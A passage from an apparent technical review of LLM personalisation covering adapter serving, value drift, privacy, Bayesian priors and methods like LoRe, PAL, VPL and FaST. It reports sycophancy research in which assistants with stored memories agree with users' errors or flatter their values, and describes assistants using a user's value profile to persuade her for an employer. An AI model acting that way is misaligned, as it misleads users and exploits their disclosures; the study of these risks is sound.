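All adapters share U and V, but each adapter i has its own small matrix Σ_i, which contains 256 numbers at a shared rank of 16. The method served more than 1,000 adapters at 80% of the throughput of a single adapter. For large collections, it used separate groups of similar adapters.

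However, those adapters were for tasks, not users. Gabrielsson and colleagues prove that if n adapters have equal size and nothing in common, one shared basis of rank r can keep at most r²/n of their total squared size, or about 26% for 1,000 adapters at rank 16. Users' adapters probably compress better, since Tan and colleagues found that they resemble one another. But compression keeps what many adapters share and discards what is unusual, so it could remove what makes one user's adapter personal, and average accuracy might not reveal the loss.

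Developers can also reduce the number of GPUs they need by assigning adapters to servers according to each adapter's rank and popularity. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) did this with 50 to 200 adapters and needed up to 50% fewer GPUs than S-LoRA for the same load.

### Corrections and changes of mind

Suppose the woman's father recovers, and she tells the assistant that family no longer comes first. With a written profile, she can lower her score for caring from 0.9 to 0.1. The combined score for caring in the earlier example then becomes 0.1, behind self-direction at 0.6 and security at 0.15, and caring drops out of the next prompt.

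A system that learned from her choices adjusts more slowly. If it has 30 comparisons that favour family and weighs them all equally, she must make 30 opposite choices just to balance them. If each new comparison instead reduces the weight of every earlier one by 10%, seven opposite choices are enough to tip the balance. But her whole history then never counts for more than ten new comparisons, so the system also forgets values that have not changed.

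Guan and colleagues list such drift among the main technical challenges of personalised alignment. It is hard to distinguish from an effect of context. In their example, the same person may want professional answers in technical discussions and empathetic ones in casual conversation. A user who makes career-first choices for a week may only have been asking about work that week. Asking her directly would resolve this faster than waiting for more comparisons.

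When a user's values change, her adapter needs more training, because it has no separate entry for a value such as caring that someone could edit. The developer can continue training on her new choices, which may leave traces of the old ones, or remove the outdated comparisons and retrain from the starting point. A system that represents her by a few weights on shared reward directions only needs to refit those weights.

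After replacing the base model, a developer can still use written profiles and saved comparisons but should test the prompts again. Weights on reward directions also remain usable as long as the reward model stays the same. Token-by-token guidance needs two models that split text into tokens in compatible ways. Ma and colleagues' selector takes the generator's activations as input, so it would need retraining.

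Steering vectors and adapters work only with the model they were built for, so a developer who changes models has to rebuild them. To rebuild the vectors for 19 values from about 137 pairs each, the developer would process about 5,200 responses once and then search again for the best layers and strengths. Rebuilding a million personal adapters on one machine would take 231 days at OPPU's 20 seconds each. At Profile-to-PEFT's 0.57 seconds each, it would take under a week, not counting the time to retrain the hypernetwork first.

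Retraining also requires the developer to keep every user's original data. A developer that deletes a user's conversations after training her adapter protects her privacy, but can't train an equivalent adapter for the next model.

### Where a user's values are kept

Consumer assistants mostly personalise through text. In 2023, OpenAI let ChatGPT users write custom instructions that apply across conversations. In 2024, it added saved memories, which users can read and delete. Both reach the model as part of its prompt. In 2025, OpenAI also let ChatGPT draw on past conversations more generally, which makes it harder for users to see what influenced an answer.

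Companies usually train adapters for customers through fine-tuning services for developers. Gabrielsson and colleagues estimate that such services have thousands or even hundreds of thousands of users. This shows that training adapters at this scale is feasible, but customers typically supply data for a particular task, so it doesn't show that any company trains an adapter for each chatbot user's values.

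Poole and Jahanbakhsh treat value profiles as sensitive personal data and consider informed, revocable consent a precondition for using them, whether the profiles come from questionnaires or are inferred from behaviour. Informed consent is harder for inferred profiles, because a user may not know that the system has ranked tradition near the bottom of her values. If that ranking is wrong, a profile with named scores at least lets her find the mistake. Ten weights on unnamed reward directions take less space, but she couldn't interpret them.

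Users can't read adapters either, but someone with access to the weights can learn a lot from them. Anyone who has the adapter and the base model can compute DPO's score for any text from the log ratio of its probabilities with and without the adapter. They could then compare the scores of an answer that puts the father first and one that puts the career first. With β at 0.1, a difference of 20 between the log ratios gives a score gap of 2, which predicts that the user would choose the family-first answer 88% of the time. Repeating this with pairs for all 19 values would produce a rough profile of someone who never filled in a questionnaire. The profile would be unreliable if the adapter had mostly learned tone or length.

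Training an adapter on a person's own writing makes the model assign her sentences a higher probability, so an attacker could test whether she wrote a particular sentence and might get the model to reproduce private text. Liu and colleagues warn that personalisation may inadvertently encode sensitive information. They also describe systems that keep personal parameters on the user's phone while the base model runs in the cloud. PerFit's small modules suit this arrangement because there is less to transmit. The arrangement reduces what the company stores, although a server that applies the parameters still receives them.

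Deletion is simplest when everything about a user is stored in one place. A company can erase a profile, a set of comparisons or a personal adapter like any other file. But OPPU, PerFit and the learned-embedding methods first train shared weights on many people's data. If a user's data was included, deleting her personal component leaves her influence on the shared weights, and removing that influence with certainty requires retraining them without her data. The same problem affects a hypernetwork, a shared set of reward directions or a compressed basis built using her data.

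### The same profile as a tool for persuasion

Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that advice matched to someone's values is also likely to persuade them. An employer's recruiting assistant that knew how much the woman cares about her father could tell her that the new salary would pay for his treatment. If her profile were different, it could praise the independence the job offers. In both cases, she would have given the information to get better advice, and the assistant would use it to serve the employer.

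Poole and Jahanbakhsh do not measure persuasion, and their reader study gives little idea of how large the effect might be. Readers noticed only a small shift towards the targeted values, but even that could matter to someone who is undecided. They conclude that no change to the method can remove the risk, because persuasion and useful advice rely on the same ability. They recommend safeguards in deployment, such as telling users when content is tailored to their values. A company could also bar advertisers and other business customers from using the profiles.

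### What should stay the same for every user

Guan and colleagues propose that helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness set limits for everyone, and that personal preferences apply only within those limits. Their scoring rule shows why these should be limits rather than more weighted preferences. It rates a response on several dimensions and multiplies each rating by the user's stance on that dimension, from −1 to 1. Suppose a user dislikes bad news and has a stance of −0.8 towards frankness about risks. A frank answer rated 0.9 then loses 0.72 points, while a vague one rated 0.2 loses only 0.16. If nothing else differs, the system chooses the vague answer. A minimum standard of honesty would exclude the vague answer before the user's preferences were applied.

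The assistant can use the values of the woman with the job offer to decide which considerations come first and how much space each gets. Her values should not change what it tells her about her father's prognosis, her legal right to leave or the uncertainty in either.

The line is less clear on other subjects. Guan and colleagues give an example of acceptable personalisation in which two users ask what happens after death, and one receives a biological account while the other receives an answer from Christian scripture. An assistant can honestly report what a religion teaches, but a developer must still decide whether it may answer as a believer would when the user has not asked it to.

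Sycophancy is agreeing with the user when the assistant should not. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with memory, separates three kinds: accepting a factual error, confirming a memory the assistant does not have, and endorsing an exaggerated claim about values. The assistant might agree with the woman that her father's symptoms are harmless, that she had already decided to decline the job, or that only a selfish daughter would consider taking it. The third kind is the hardest to distinguish from personalisation, because a response that fits her values can look like one that flatters them.

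Several experiments suggest that stored information about a user increases sycophancy. *PersistBench* (2026) gave five models 200 questions, with and without memories of the user. Removing the memories substantially reduced sycophancy in all five, but the average failure rate was still about 30%. The language model that judged the answers saw the memories in both conditions, so it may have counted some chance agreement as sycophancy.

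The way a system stores information also affects sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models, comparing three memory systems with giving the model the earlier conversations themselves. The memory systems produced more sycophancy, and the step that extracts memories from conversations added substantially to it, possibly because extraction drops qualifications. If the woman said that her father might be exaggerating but that she wasn't sure, and the system records only that she thinks he is exaggerating, the model has a firmer opinion to agree with. Two countermeasures reduced sycophancy on the paper's own benchmark without lowering results on others.

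*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles were generally associated with more agreement, but not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model was poor at building profiles. Information about the user did not increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1 either. The paper recommends that personalisation do more than mirror a user's preferences and values. This recommendation is a problem for any method scored only on how closely its answers match a profile.

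These experiments all put information about the user into the prompt, mostly as memories, which can include beliefs as well as values. A list of priorities gives a model fewer factual claims to agree with, so it may cause less sycophancy, but that needs testing. Per-user training could cause more. If the woman tends to pick answers that agree with her, her comparisons will teach the adapter to agree, and she can't find and delete what it learned as she could a saved memory. The safety losses that Dong and colleagues measured don't settle the question, since they were larger in the pooled model than in the personal ones. A more direct test would be to ask the same factual questions under opposite profiles, or with adapters trained on opposite choices, and count how often the answers change.

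## How a prior reduces the number of answers needed

A written profile and an adapter both depend on information about the user, and a new user has supplied almost none. Developers can use what they know about other people in place of some of her answers. For a single value, a short calculation gives the number of answers this replaces.

### One value and one user

Let w be the weight that the woman with the job offer gives to family over career. She compares two answers that differ only in how far they put family first. If that difference is x, the gap between their Bradley-Terry scores is w·x. When x = 1, she picks the family-first answer 50% of the time if w is 0 and 73% of the time if w is 1.

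The system starts from a normal distribution over w. The precision of a distribution is 1 divided by its variance, and precisions add:

posterior precision = prior precision + n · x² · p(1 − p)

Here n is the number of comparisons and p is the probability of her choice. The term x²p(1 − p) is the Fisher information, which measures how much one comparison narrows the range of plausible weights. For a near-even choice with x = 1, each comparison adds about 0.25. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) give the version for many features in *Reviving The Classics* and use it to decide which pairs of responses annotators should judge.

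Suppose the developer wants the estimate of w to have a variance of 0.1, which is a precision of 10. The typical error in w is then 0.32, enough to shift the predicted probability of a near-even choice by about 8 percentage points. Both priors below are centred at 0. The broad prior has a variance of 4, which means about two-thirds of users pick family first between 12% and 88% of the time. The informative prior has a variance of 0.25, which narrows that range to between 38% and 62%.

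- Broad prior: (10 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 39 comparisons
- Informative prior: (10 − 4) / 0.25 = 24 comparisons

The informative prior therefore reduces the number of comparisons needed by 15. A stricter target would raise both totals by the same amount, so the reduction would still be 15.

Statisticians who design clinical trials measure the strength of a prior as a number of patients. *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* describes a prior's effective sample size, in simple cases, as the number of observations the prior is worth, and notes that different methods can give different values. *Enhancing interpretability for Bayesian basket trial designs by effective sample size* counts the extra data that a vague prior would need to match the informative one, which gives 15 answers here. *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials*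 instead uses the sample size at which the expected information equals the prior's precision. This gives about 17, because it subtracts nothing for the vague prior and allows for users whose choices are less evenly split.

The number of comparisons a prior saves also depends on the questions. If one answer is so much better in other respects that she would pick it 88% of the time, p(1 − p) falls to 0.105. Reaching the target then takes 93 comparisons from the broad prior and 57 from the informative one, so the informative prior saves 36. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) similarly notes that when a reward model is updated one choice at a time, a choice it already predicted with near certainty hardly changes the estimate.

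All these figures assume that the posterior is approximately a normal curve around its peak (a Laplace approximation) and that w stays fixed while she answers. The approximation is good for the informative prior, but it underestimates the remaining variance for the broad prior when answers are few. By the formula, one choice cuts the broad prior's variance from 4 to 2, whereas an exact calculation gives 2.5.

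### When the prior is wrong about her

The system's estimate of w is a precision-weighted average of the prior's centre and the value that best fits her choices. After 24 comparisons, her choices contribute a precision of 6. The informative prior contributes 4, so it has 40% of the weight. The broad prior would have 4%.

If her true weight lies a distance b from the centre, the informative prior pulls the estimate back by 0.4b on average. Chance variation in her choices adds a second error, with variance 0.6² × 1/6 = 0.06. The same steps for the broad prior give the second line:

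- Informative prior: expected squared error = 0.16b² + 0.06
- Broad prior: expected squared error = 0.0016b² + 0.154

The two priors work equally well when b is about 0.77 or −0.77, which means the user picks the family-first answer 68% or 32% of the time, respectively. The broad prior works better for users further from zero. These values are about 1.5 of the informative prior's standard deviations from zero, so 12% of users lie beyond them if that prior describes the population correctly.

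A developer could try to protect them with a prior in between. The table gives the expected squared error after 24 comparisons.

| Distance b | Variance 0.25 | Variance 1 | Variance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.122 | 0.154 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.128 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 0.220 | 0.143 | 0.155 |

The middle prior does better than the other two at a distance of 1, but it saves only 3 comparisons relative to the broad prior, so it protects users at that distance by giving up most of the saving. With the informative prior, a user at that distance needs about 34 comparisons to reach the accuracy that the broad prior gives after 24. These users' priorities differ most from everyone else's, and ordinary pooled training already serves them worst.

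The 12% is a minimum in that it holds only if the prior is correct. If the true standard deviation between users is 1 instead of 0.5, 44% of them lie more than 0.77 from the prior's centre, and the informative prior has a larger average error than the broad one (0.22 against 0.155). Misplacing the prior's centre increases the error less in this example. If the population's true average is 0.5 away from the prior's, 30% of users would do better with the broad prior, but the informative one still has a slightly lower average error (0.14 against 0.154).

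Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, found this kind of overconfidence when they built normal priors around a language model's estimates of how people trade off attributes such as price and travel time. When they also took the width of the prior from the model's ranges, they had to widen those ranges about 16-fold before the prior learned from travellers' choices as quickly as one with a fixed variance of 1. They also tried asking the model eight times and using the spread of its answers, but the resulting prior was again too narrow to learn from. The spread reflected randomness in the model's output, which has little to do with how much travellers differ.

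An informative prior can be further from the user's true values and still help when there are very few answers. After three comparisons, the formulas give a break-even distance of about 1.05, or two standard deviations. The true distance is probably greater, because the formulas overstate how well the broad prior performs. More generally, *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) proves worst-case bounds on how much a wrong prior can harm a decision-maker's performance, with short tasks in mind because they leave little time to correct the prior.

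### Several values at once

A prior over several values also records how they vary together, so an answer about one can narrow the estimate of another. Suppose that dependability and caring, which are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, each have a prior variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The woman gives one answer about caring with a noise variance of 1, for example by rating its importance on a slider. This is as informative as four near-even comparisons. It halves the variance for caring, and for dependability

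new variance = 1 − 0.6² / (1 + 1) = 0.82

The numerator is the squared covariance, and the denominator is the prior variance of caring plus the noise. If her rating is 1 point higher than expected, the estimate for caring rises by 0.5 and the estimate for dependability by 0.3. The variance for dependability falls to 0.82, about as far as one direct comparison about dependability would reduce it. So four comparisons' worth of information on caring also provides nearly one comparison's worth on dependability. Answers about caring cannot fully replace direct questions about dependability, because even an unlimited number of them would leave its variance at 0.64.

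An answer about one value is just as informative about a value that conflicts with it. If stimulation and security have a correlation of −0.6, an answer about security reduces the variance for stimulation to the same 0.82, but moves the two estimates in opposite directions.

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, use a prior of this form for dilemmas about self-driving cars. They model each person's moral weights as drawn from a normal distribution for that person's group. The distribution includes covariances between the weights, so a choice that reveals how much someone values infants also informs the estimate of how much they value pregnant women. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, apply the same principle to preferences about explanations. Users who want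 more detail often want worked examples too, and the method uses such correlations to predict preferences that users were not asked about.

Borrowing information across values fails if the assumed correlation does not hold for the people concerned. Suppose the developer assumes a correlation of 0.6, but the two values are unrelated among users like her. Her answer about caring still moves the estimate for dependability, and the expected squared error of that estimate rises from 1 to 1.18 instead of falling to 0.82. In this example, the assumption helps as long as the true correlation is above 0.3.

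Arcanjo and colleagues provide some evidence that the shape of a prior matters mainly after the first answer. Their standard prior gave every weight the same variance and no correlations. They then kept the language model's guesses as the centre but used variances and correlations estimated from surveyed people. This changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points before any choices, but sped up learning on six of seven datasets. The experiment does not separate the effect of the correlations from that of the unequal variances.

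### A few shared directions instead of many weights

Advice can differ in thousands of ways, and a system that gives each its own weight has to learn them all from the same few answers. Suppose again that users vary around the average with a variance of 0.25, now measured on the predicted gap for a typical comparison. This variation comes equally from K independent weights, and each comparison involves all K features. Each weight then has a prior variance of 0.25/K, and n near-even comparisons leave the predicted gap with a variance of

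K / (4K + 0.25n)

Setting this to 0.1 gives n = 24K.

| Free weights K | Variance left after 30 comparisons | Comparisons needed for a variance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 24 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 192 |
| 4,096 | 0.25 | about 98,000 |

With 4,096 weights, the system learns almost nothing about her from 30 comparisons. Learning from real conversations is easier than the table suggests, because comparisons about similar subjects vary in similar ways, and the system only has to learn the weights that affect those comparisons. The table still shows why so many methods fit fewer weights to each user.

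A shared basis reduces the number of answers needed because the system fits only a new user's position along K directions learned from many people. *LoRe* (2025) does this with reward functions. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) uses the components of one LoRA adapter as the shared directions and gives each user a coordinate for each component.

Theory also supports sharing part of an adapter. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses reward models with a d₁ × d₂ matrix of parameters. If every parameter is free, the number of comparisons needed from each user grows in proportion to d₁d₂. If N users share one of the two matrices in a rank-k adapter, it grows with k(d₁/N + d₂), where d₁ is divided by N because all the users' comparisons help to learn the shared matrix. With 4,096 rows and columns, rank 8 and 1,000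 users, the second expression is about 500 times smaller. The constants are unknown, so this compares rates of growth, not the number of comparisons a developer would need.

Using only K directions is an extreme prior. It sets the variance to zero in every other direction, so no number of answers can move the estimate outside those K. The bound that Liu, Wang and colleagues prove on a user's loss therefore includes the squared distance between her ideal parameters and the best approximation to them under the shared structure, and this term does not shrink as she supplies more data. Suppose the woman sees looking after her father as a religious duty, and this changes a typical gap by 0.5 in a way that none of the K directions can express. The system's squared error for her then never falls below 0.25, the variance it started with.

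Limits on the weights can also leave some users' preferences unrepresented. *LoRe* requires each user's weights to be non-negative and to sum to 1. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues tested this on simulated users who often wanted opposite things (*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, 2026). With a single direction, *LoRe* predicted 51% of their choices, because it could not represent someone who disliked what others liked. A version that allowed negative weights predicted 89%, also with one direction.

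It is hard to measure how much of a real user lies outside a shared basis. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) trained separate adapters for many people and found the 32 output directions that some users' adapters had most in common. These directions accounted for 54% to 68% of the squared size of other users' adapters, compared with under 1% for random directions. The remaining 32% to 46% lay outside the shared directions, though some of that would be noise from training on one person's limited history.

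Squared size is also a poor guide to usefulness. In a second analysis, Sui and colleagues worked out which changes to the model's activations would improve its answers to a user's new questions, and how well the user's history predicted those changes. On two classification tasks, eight shared directions per layer contained only 13% and 17% of the changes' squared size, but kept 35% and 29% of the history's ability to predict them. The shared directions therefore held more of what the system could learn about a person than their squared size suggests.

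### Regularisation as a prior

None of this is specific to methods that leave the model frozen. In per-user fine-tuning, the penalty λ‖θ_u − θ_0‖² on moving the user's weights θ_u away from the starting weights θ_0 is a normal prior in another form. A prior with its centre at θ_0 and variance τ² for each weight has a density proportional to

exp(−‖θ_u − θ_0‖² / 2τ²)

Multiplying this by the probability of the user's choices and taking the negative logarithm gives

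comparison loss + ‖θ_u − θ_0‖² / 2τ²

apart from a constant. The penalty strength is therefore λ = 1/(2τ²), and training to the minimum finds the peak of the posterior. The informative prior above corresponds to λ = 2 and the broad one to λ = 0.125. If θ_0 comes from training on other people, their data save the new user answers in the same way as before.

The correspondence assumes that the loss is a sum over comparisons, but training code often uses the average. With an average, λ must be inversely proportional to the number of comparisons to represent the same prior. If a developer tunes λ on users with 24 comparisons and keeps it for a user with 240, the prior's variance is in effect ten times smaller for that user. Her weights then move no further from the average than they would with 24 comparisons.

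Developers can also build in a prior without a penalty. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) includes a baseline that trains one adapter on all users' data, then continues training a copy for each user. Stopping this second stage early acts much like a penalty. *Bayesian Low-Rank Factorization for Robust Model Adaptation* (2025) makes the prior explicit for a speech recogniser, using a normal distribution around zero for the weights in one of the adapter's matrices. Setting that matrix to zero leaves the pre-trained model unchanged, so the prior is centred on the pre-trained model.

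Eldagla and colleagues apply the same kind of penalty to weights on a shared basis. They write each user's weights as the population's average plus a personal deviation, and penalise the size of the deviation. The deviations predicted simulated users' choices well, but on real data, fitting them to between 5 and 50 comparisons never beat using the population's average alone. A prior can reduce the number of answers needed, but it can't help if the chosen features don't capture anything personal in those answers.

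A single λ for a whole adapter is a crude prior, since it treats all 4.2 million weights as equally likely to differ between people. A better prior would allow large changes along the directions in which users are known to differ and small changes elsewhere. A shared basis is the strictest version, because it allows no changes outside those directions. A developer could instead estimate the covariance between users' weights and use it in the penalty, which would still allow some change for a user who doesn't fit the usual pattern.

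### Why the benefit fades

The informative prior contributes a fixed precision of 4, while each near-even comparison adds 0.25. The prior's weight in the estimate therefore falls from 40% after 24 comparisons to 14% after 100 and under 2% after 1,000. The variances under the two priors also converge, from 0.10 and 0.16 after 24 comparisons to 0.034 and 0.040 after 100. By 1,000 the difference is negligible, because the informative prior still saves only 15 comparisons.

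Shen and colleagues cite the general result behind this, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Under mild conditions, the spread of the posterior comes to depend only on the information in the data, whatever the prior. One condition is that the prior gives some probability to values around the true one. A basis that leaves out a user's main concern violates this condition, so the resulting error remains however many questions she answers.

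Accuracy can level out sooner than variance, because predicting a choice only requires ranking the right option first. In Arcanjo and colleagues' experiments, the informative prior lost its lead in accuracy over an uninformed one after a single observed choice on three of seven datasets. Its predicted probabilities remained better for longer. A developer who only measures accuracy may therefore conclude too early that the prior has stopped helping.

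The prior's influence also fades separately for each value. A thousand choices about code style give the system almost no information on how the woman weighs her father against her career, so when she first asks about him, it depends on its prior nearly as much as it would for a stranger. Bose and colleagues note that cold start recurs for people with long histories whenever a task depends on preferences that earlier conversations did not cover.

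A system that discounts old answers always gives its prior some weight. With the earlier discount of 10% per new comparison, the user's past answers contribute a precision of at most 2.5, so the informative prior always has at least 62% of the weight and the broad prior at least 9%. A developer who wants the system to follow changes in the user's values quickly must therefore take more care that the prior is right, because an error in it will affect the system's responses for as long as she uses it.

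## Priors learned from other users' choices

The prior variances of 4 and 0.25 in the calculations above were assumptions. A developer with records of earlier users' choices can instead estimate the average weight, the spread around it and the correlations between weights, and use these estimates as the prior for the next user.

### A group norm for moral dilemmas

Kim and colleagues learned priors from users' choices on the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In one dilemma, staying on course kills three elderly people who are crossing against the light, and swerving kills three passengers, including a child. Each session has 13 dilemmas.

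The dilemmas use 20 kinds of character. Kim and colleagues translate these and the traffic details into 18 features, so that a female doctor counts towards both "female" and "doctor". A respondent's weights on the features give each outcome a utility, and the difference between the two utilities sets the probability of swerving, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The weights of respondent i come from the group's distribution:

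w_i ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

Here w_g is the group's average, or norm, and Σ_g holds the variances and covariances. The model estimates w_g, Σ_g and every respondent's own weights jointly.

Kim and colleagues sampled ten thousand respondents, but their accuracy test used groups of 4 to 128. The model learned from each person's first eight choices and predicted the other five. Accuracy rose with the size of the group, although each person still supplied eight choices. A benchmark that estimated each respondent's weights separately did not improve in larger groups, because one person's choices did not affect anyone else's estimate.

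The single-weight example from earlier shows how quickly such a gain levels off. Suppose people vary with a variance of 0.25, and each has made eight near-even choices, which measure that person's weight with a variance of 0.5. The average over N people then has a variance of 0.75/N. A new user's prior must cover both the spread between people and the uncertainty about their average:

prior variance = 0.25 + 0.75/N

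With data from four earlier users, a new user needs 31 comparisons to reach the target variance of 0.1. This falls to 26 comparisons with 32 earlier users and 24 with an unlimited number. Learning the correlations between features takes more users, since 18 features have 153 pairwise correlations.

Kim and colleagues also found that 1,727 American respondents took longer over dilemmas in which the model predicted a near-even choice. A quick choice may therefore indicate a strong preference, which would be extra evidence that requires no extra effort from the user. They leave the use of response times for future work.

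This experiment deals with values more directly than most work on language models, but it had a large advantage because the researchers chose the 18 features in advance. Nobody has labelled the two answers about the job offer with such features, so a language-model system must also work out which features to weight.

### Shared reward directions

*LoRe* learns the features from earlier users' comparisons. It writes a user's reward as

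r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

A frozen reward model turns question x and response y into e, a list of 4,096 numbers. Each of the K columns of V is a reward direction, and w_u holds the user's K weights. Suppose there are two directions. The answer that starts with the father scores 2 on the first and 0 on the second, and the answer that starts with the career scores 0 and 1. For a user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the answers' total scores are 1.4 and 0.3, so she picks the answer that starts with the father 75% of the time. A user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 picks that answer 40% of the time.

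Training fits V and all the earlier users' weights together. For a new user, the developer freezes V and fits only w_u to her comparisons. Earlier users therefore determine which directions are available, but don't affect which weights are considered likely for her. If she picks the father-first answer four times out of four in the example, the best-fitting weights are 1 and 0, however rare such users are.

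Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method, PReF, in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. PReF's reward is also a weighted sum, r_u = w_uᵀφ(x, y), where φ holds the scores from K shared reward functions. PReF takes its initial values from a singular value decomposition, which finds the few patterns that best reproduce a table of numbers, and it penalises large weights. Such a penalty usually acts as a normal prior centred on zero. A user with weights of zero has no preferences, which may be a worse starting point than the average user's weights. On simulated users, PReF predicted 94% of choices for users in the training data but only 81% for new users, while a pooled model predicted about 90% for both.

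*LoRe* originally reported much better results, with 71% accuracy for new PRISM participants who had about four comparisons each, 10 points above the pooled model. Eldagla and colleagues found an error in the released code, which stored preferred responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists. The rejected responses therefore reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around them, so a model could identify the preferred response by its punctuation. Correcting this lowered accuracy in Eldagla and colleagues' own run from about 98% to 59%, no better than the reward model they had started from. They say that private correspondence with LoRe's developers points to the same cause. The error may have affected the original runs differently, since the published 71% is well below 98%, but the published figure is no longer good evidence.

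### Prototypes

PAL represents each user by an ideal point, the position of the response that would suit the user best. The ideal point is a mixture of B prototypes learned from earlier users:

z_u = Q w_u

The columns of Q are the prototypes, and the user's weights are non-negative and sum to 1. A response suits the user better the smaller its distance

‖f(e(x, y)) − f(z_u)‖²

where f is a small network. For a new user, the developer fits only the B weights. An ideal point can represent someone who wants an answer to mention her father but not to dwell on him, whereas along a single reward direction more is always better. In a second version of PAL, the ideal point also depends on the question, and *LoRe* shows that this version is mathematically a shared basis.

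### Encoders and posterior collapse

Variational preference learning (VPL) does no fitting for a new user. An encoder network reads her comparisons D_u and outputs a normal distribution q over a hidden variable z, and the reward model uses z as an extra input:

r_u = R(e(x, y), z)

Training minimises

comparison loss + β · KL(q(z | D_u) ‖ p(z))

p(z) is the prior, and KL measures how far the encoder's distribution departs from it. The easiest way to reduce this penalty to zero is to output the prior for everybody. When each user supplies only a few comparisons, z hardly improves predictions, so the reward model may learn to ignore it. Researchers call this posterior collapse, and it turns VPL into a pooled model. In line with this, *LoRe* found that VPL's description of a new user hardly changed as that user supplied more comparisons.

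*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes testing for collapse by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in all of a user's comparisons, which creates an imaginary user with opposite preferences. A working encoder moves the distribution to the mirrored position and keeps its width, so a centre at (0.8, −0.3) moves to about (−0.8, 0.3). After collapse, the encoder gives nearly the same output for both users. The proposed repair uses this mirror pattern to guide the encoder's training.

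A developer can run the swap test without collecting new data. But passing the test only shows that the encoder's output depends on the user's choices. The encoder may still have learned the tone of the chosen responses instead of the priorities behind them.

### Distributions over users and bases

Lee and colleagues' own method, variational reward factorisation (VRF), combines an encoder with a shared basis. The encoder turns each comparison into a normal distribution and combines these by adding their precisions, so the user's distribution narrows with every comparison. Each of the K shared bases is also a normal distribution, with its own reward function. The weight on basis k depends on its distance from the user:

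w_k ∝ exp(−d_k / τ), where d_k = (‖μ_u − μ_k‖² + ‖σ_u − σ_k‖²) / D

μ and σ are the centres and spreads, D is the number of dimensions, and τ controls how strongly the nearest basis dominates. The second term means that two users with the same centre can get different weights if one has answered more questions. This does not simply spread a little-known user's weight more evenly, since it favours bases that are about as wide as the user's own distribution.

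VRF also makes less confident predictions when the bases disagree. If m is the weighted average gap between two responses and s² the variance of the gap across bases, it replaces m in the Bradley-Terry formula with

m / √(1 + πs²/8)

Suppose two equally weighted bases give gaps of 3 and −1. The average gap of 1 would normally predict a 73% chance that the user chooses the first response, but the variance of 4 lowers this to 65%. However, a user whose preferences are known to lie halfway between the two bases gets the same reduction as one who has answered too few questions for their preferences to be known.

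VRF's training penalty uses a prior built from the shared bases, so other users shape it too. To test what this prior adds, Lee and colleagues replaced it with a standard normal distribution. Accuracy for new users fell from 95.1% to 91.4% on simulated users, from 62.4% to 60.8% on the Reddit summaries and from 61.6% to 60.3% on PRISM. With no prior, accuracy on the simulated users was 93.5%, so the standard normal prior was worse than none there. The drops on the two human datasets were smaller but still exceeded the variation between runs.

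### A learned starting point

Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), the method in *One Adapts to Any*, also uses weights on shared reward functions, but learns where a new user's weights should start. It then adjusts them once, using her comparisons:

w_u = w_0 − α∇L(w_0; D_u)

L is the Bradley-Terry loss. Its gradient, ∇L, gives the change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, so subtracting the gradient lowers the loss. To learn w_0, the system takes this step on 10% of an earlier user's comparisons, tests the adjusted weights on the other 90%, and changes w_0 and the shared reward functions to improve the test result. Because w_0 is chosen for how well the weights perform after one step, it need not match the average user's weights. w_0 acts as the centre of the prior, and the step size α limits how far the new user's data can move the estimate from it.

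On new PRISM users, MRM reached 64.9% accuracy, compared with 64.2% for a pooled model and 63.1% for fitting each user's weights without the learned starting point. Separate fitting therefore lost 1.1 points relative to the pooled model, and avoiding that loss accounts for most of MRM's 1.8-point improvement over separate fitting. Using more than two reward functions brought no noticeable gain.

### Features found before anyone chooses

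*FaST* takes its features from a questionnaire without using anybody's choices. GPT-4o lists 20 features on which the possible responses differ, such as humour, and a smaller language model scores each response on them from 1 to 5. For a new user, the system fits only 20 weights λ:

P(user picks r) = exp(λ · φ(r)) / Σ_k exp(λ · φ(r_k))

φ(r) holds the scores of response r, and the sum covers all the responses on offer. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

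*FaST* tested this on two datasets. ELIP has eight simulated users who choose between four explanations, and DnD has ten fantasy characters who choose between three actions. Given 50 choices from each ELIP user, the system predicted 75% of new choices, compared with 72% for a reward model fine-tuned on the same choices. The fine-tuned model fitted over 99% of its training choices, so it had largely memorised them.

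On ELIP, *FaST* kept its accuracy with 16 choices, so it did at least as well as the fine-tuned model did with 50. This saving of 34 choices per user is the clearest such figure in this literature. Fitting the weights for all eight users took about seven seconds on a CPU, while fine-tuning took about 50 minutes on an A100 GPU. The seven seconds don't include scoring 400 responses on 20 features, which a developer does once for all users.

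The test was unusually easy. ELIP's users differ only in whether they want explanations that are expert or simple, long or short, and humorous or impersonal in tone. GPT-4o wrote the responses, listed the features and made the users' choices. Real people's choices are rarely as consistent, and may depend on features that GPT-4o would not list.

### How much other users' data helps

The table shows percentage accuracy for new users. Lee and colleagues ran the VRF comparisons, and the MRM comparisons come from *One Adapts to Any*. The Personal-LLM users are simulated.

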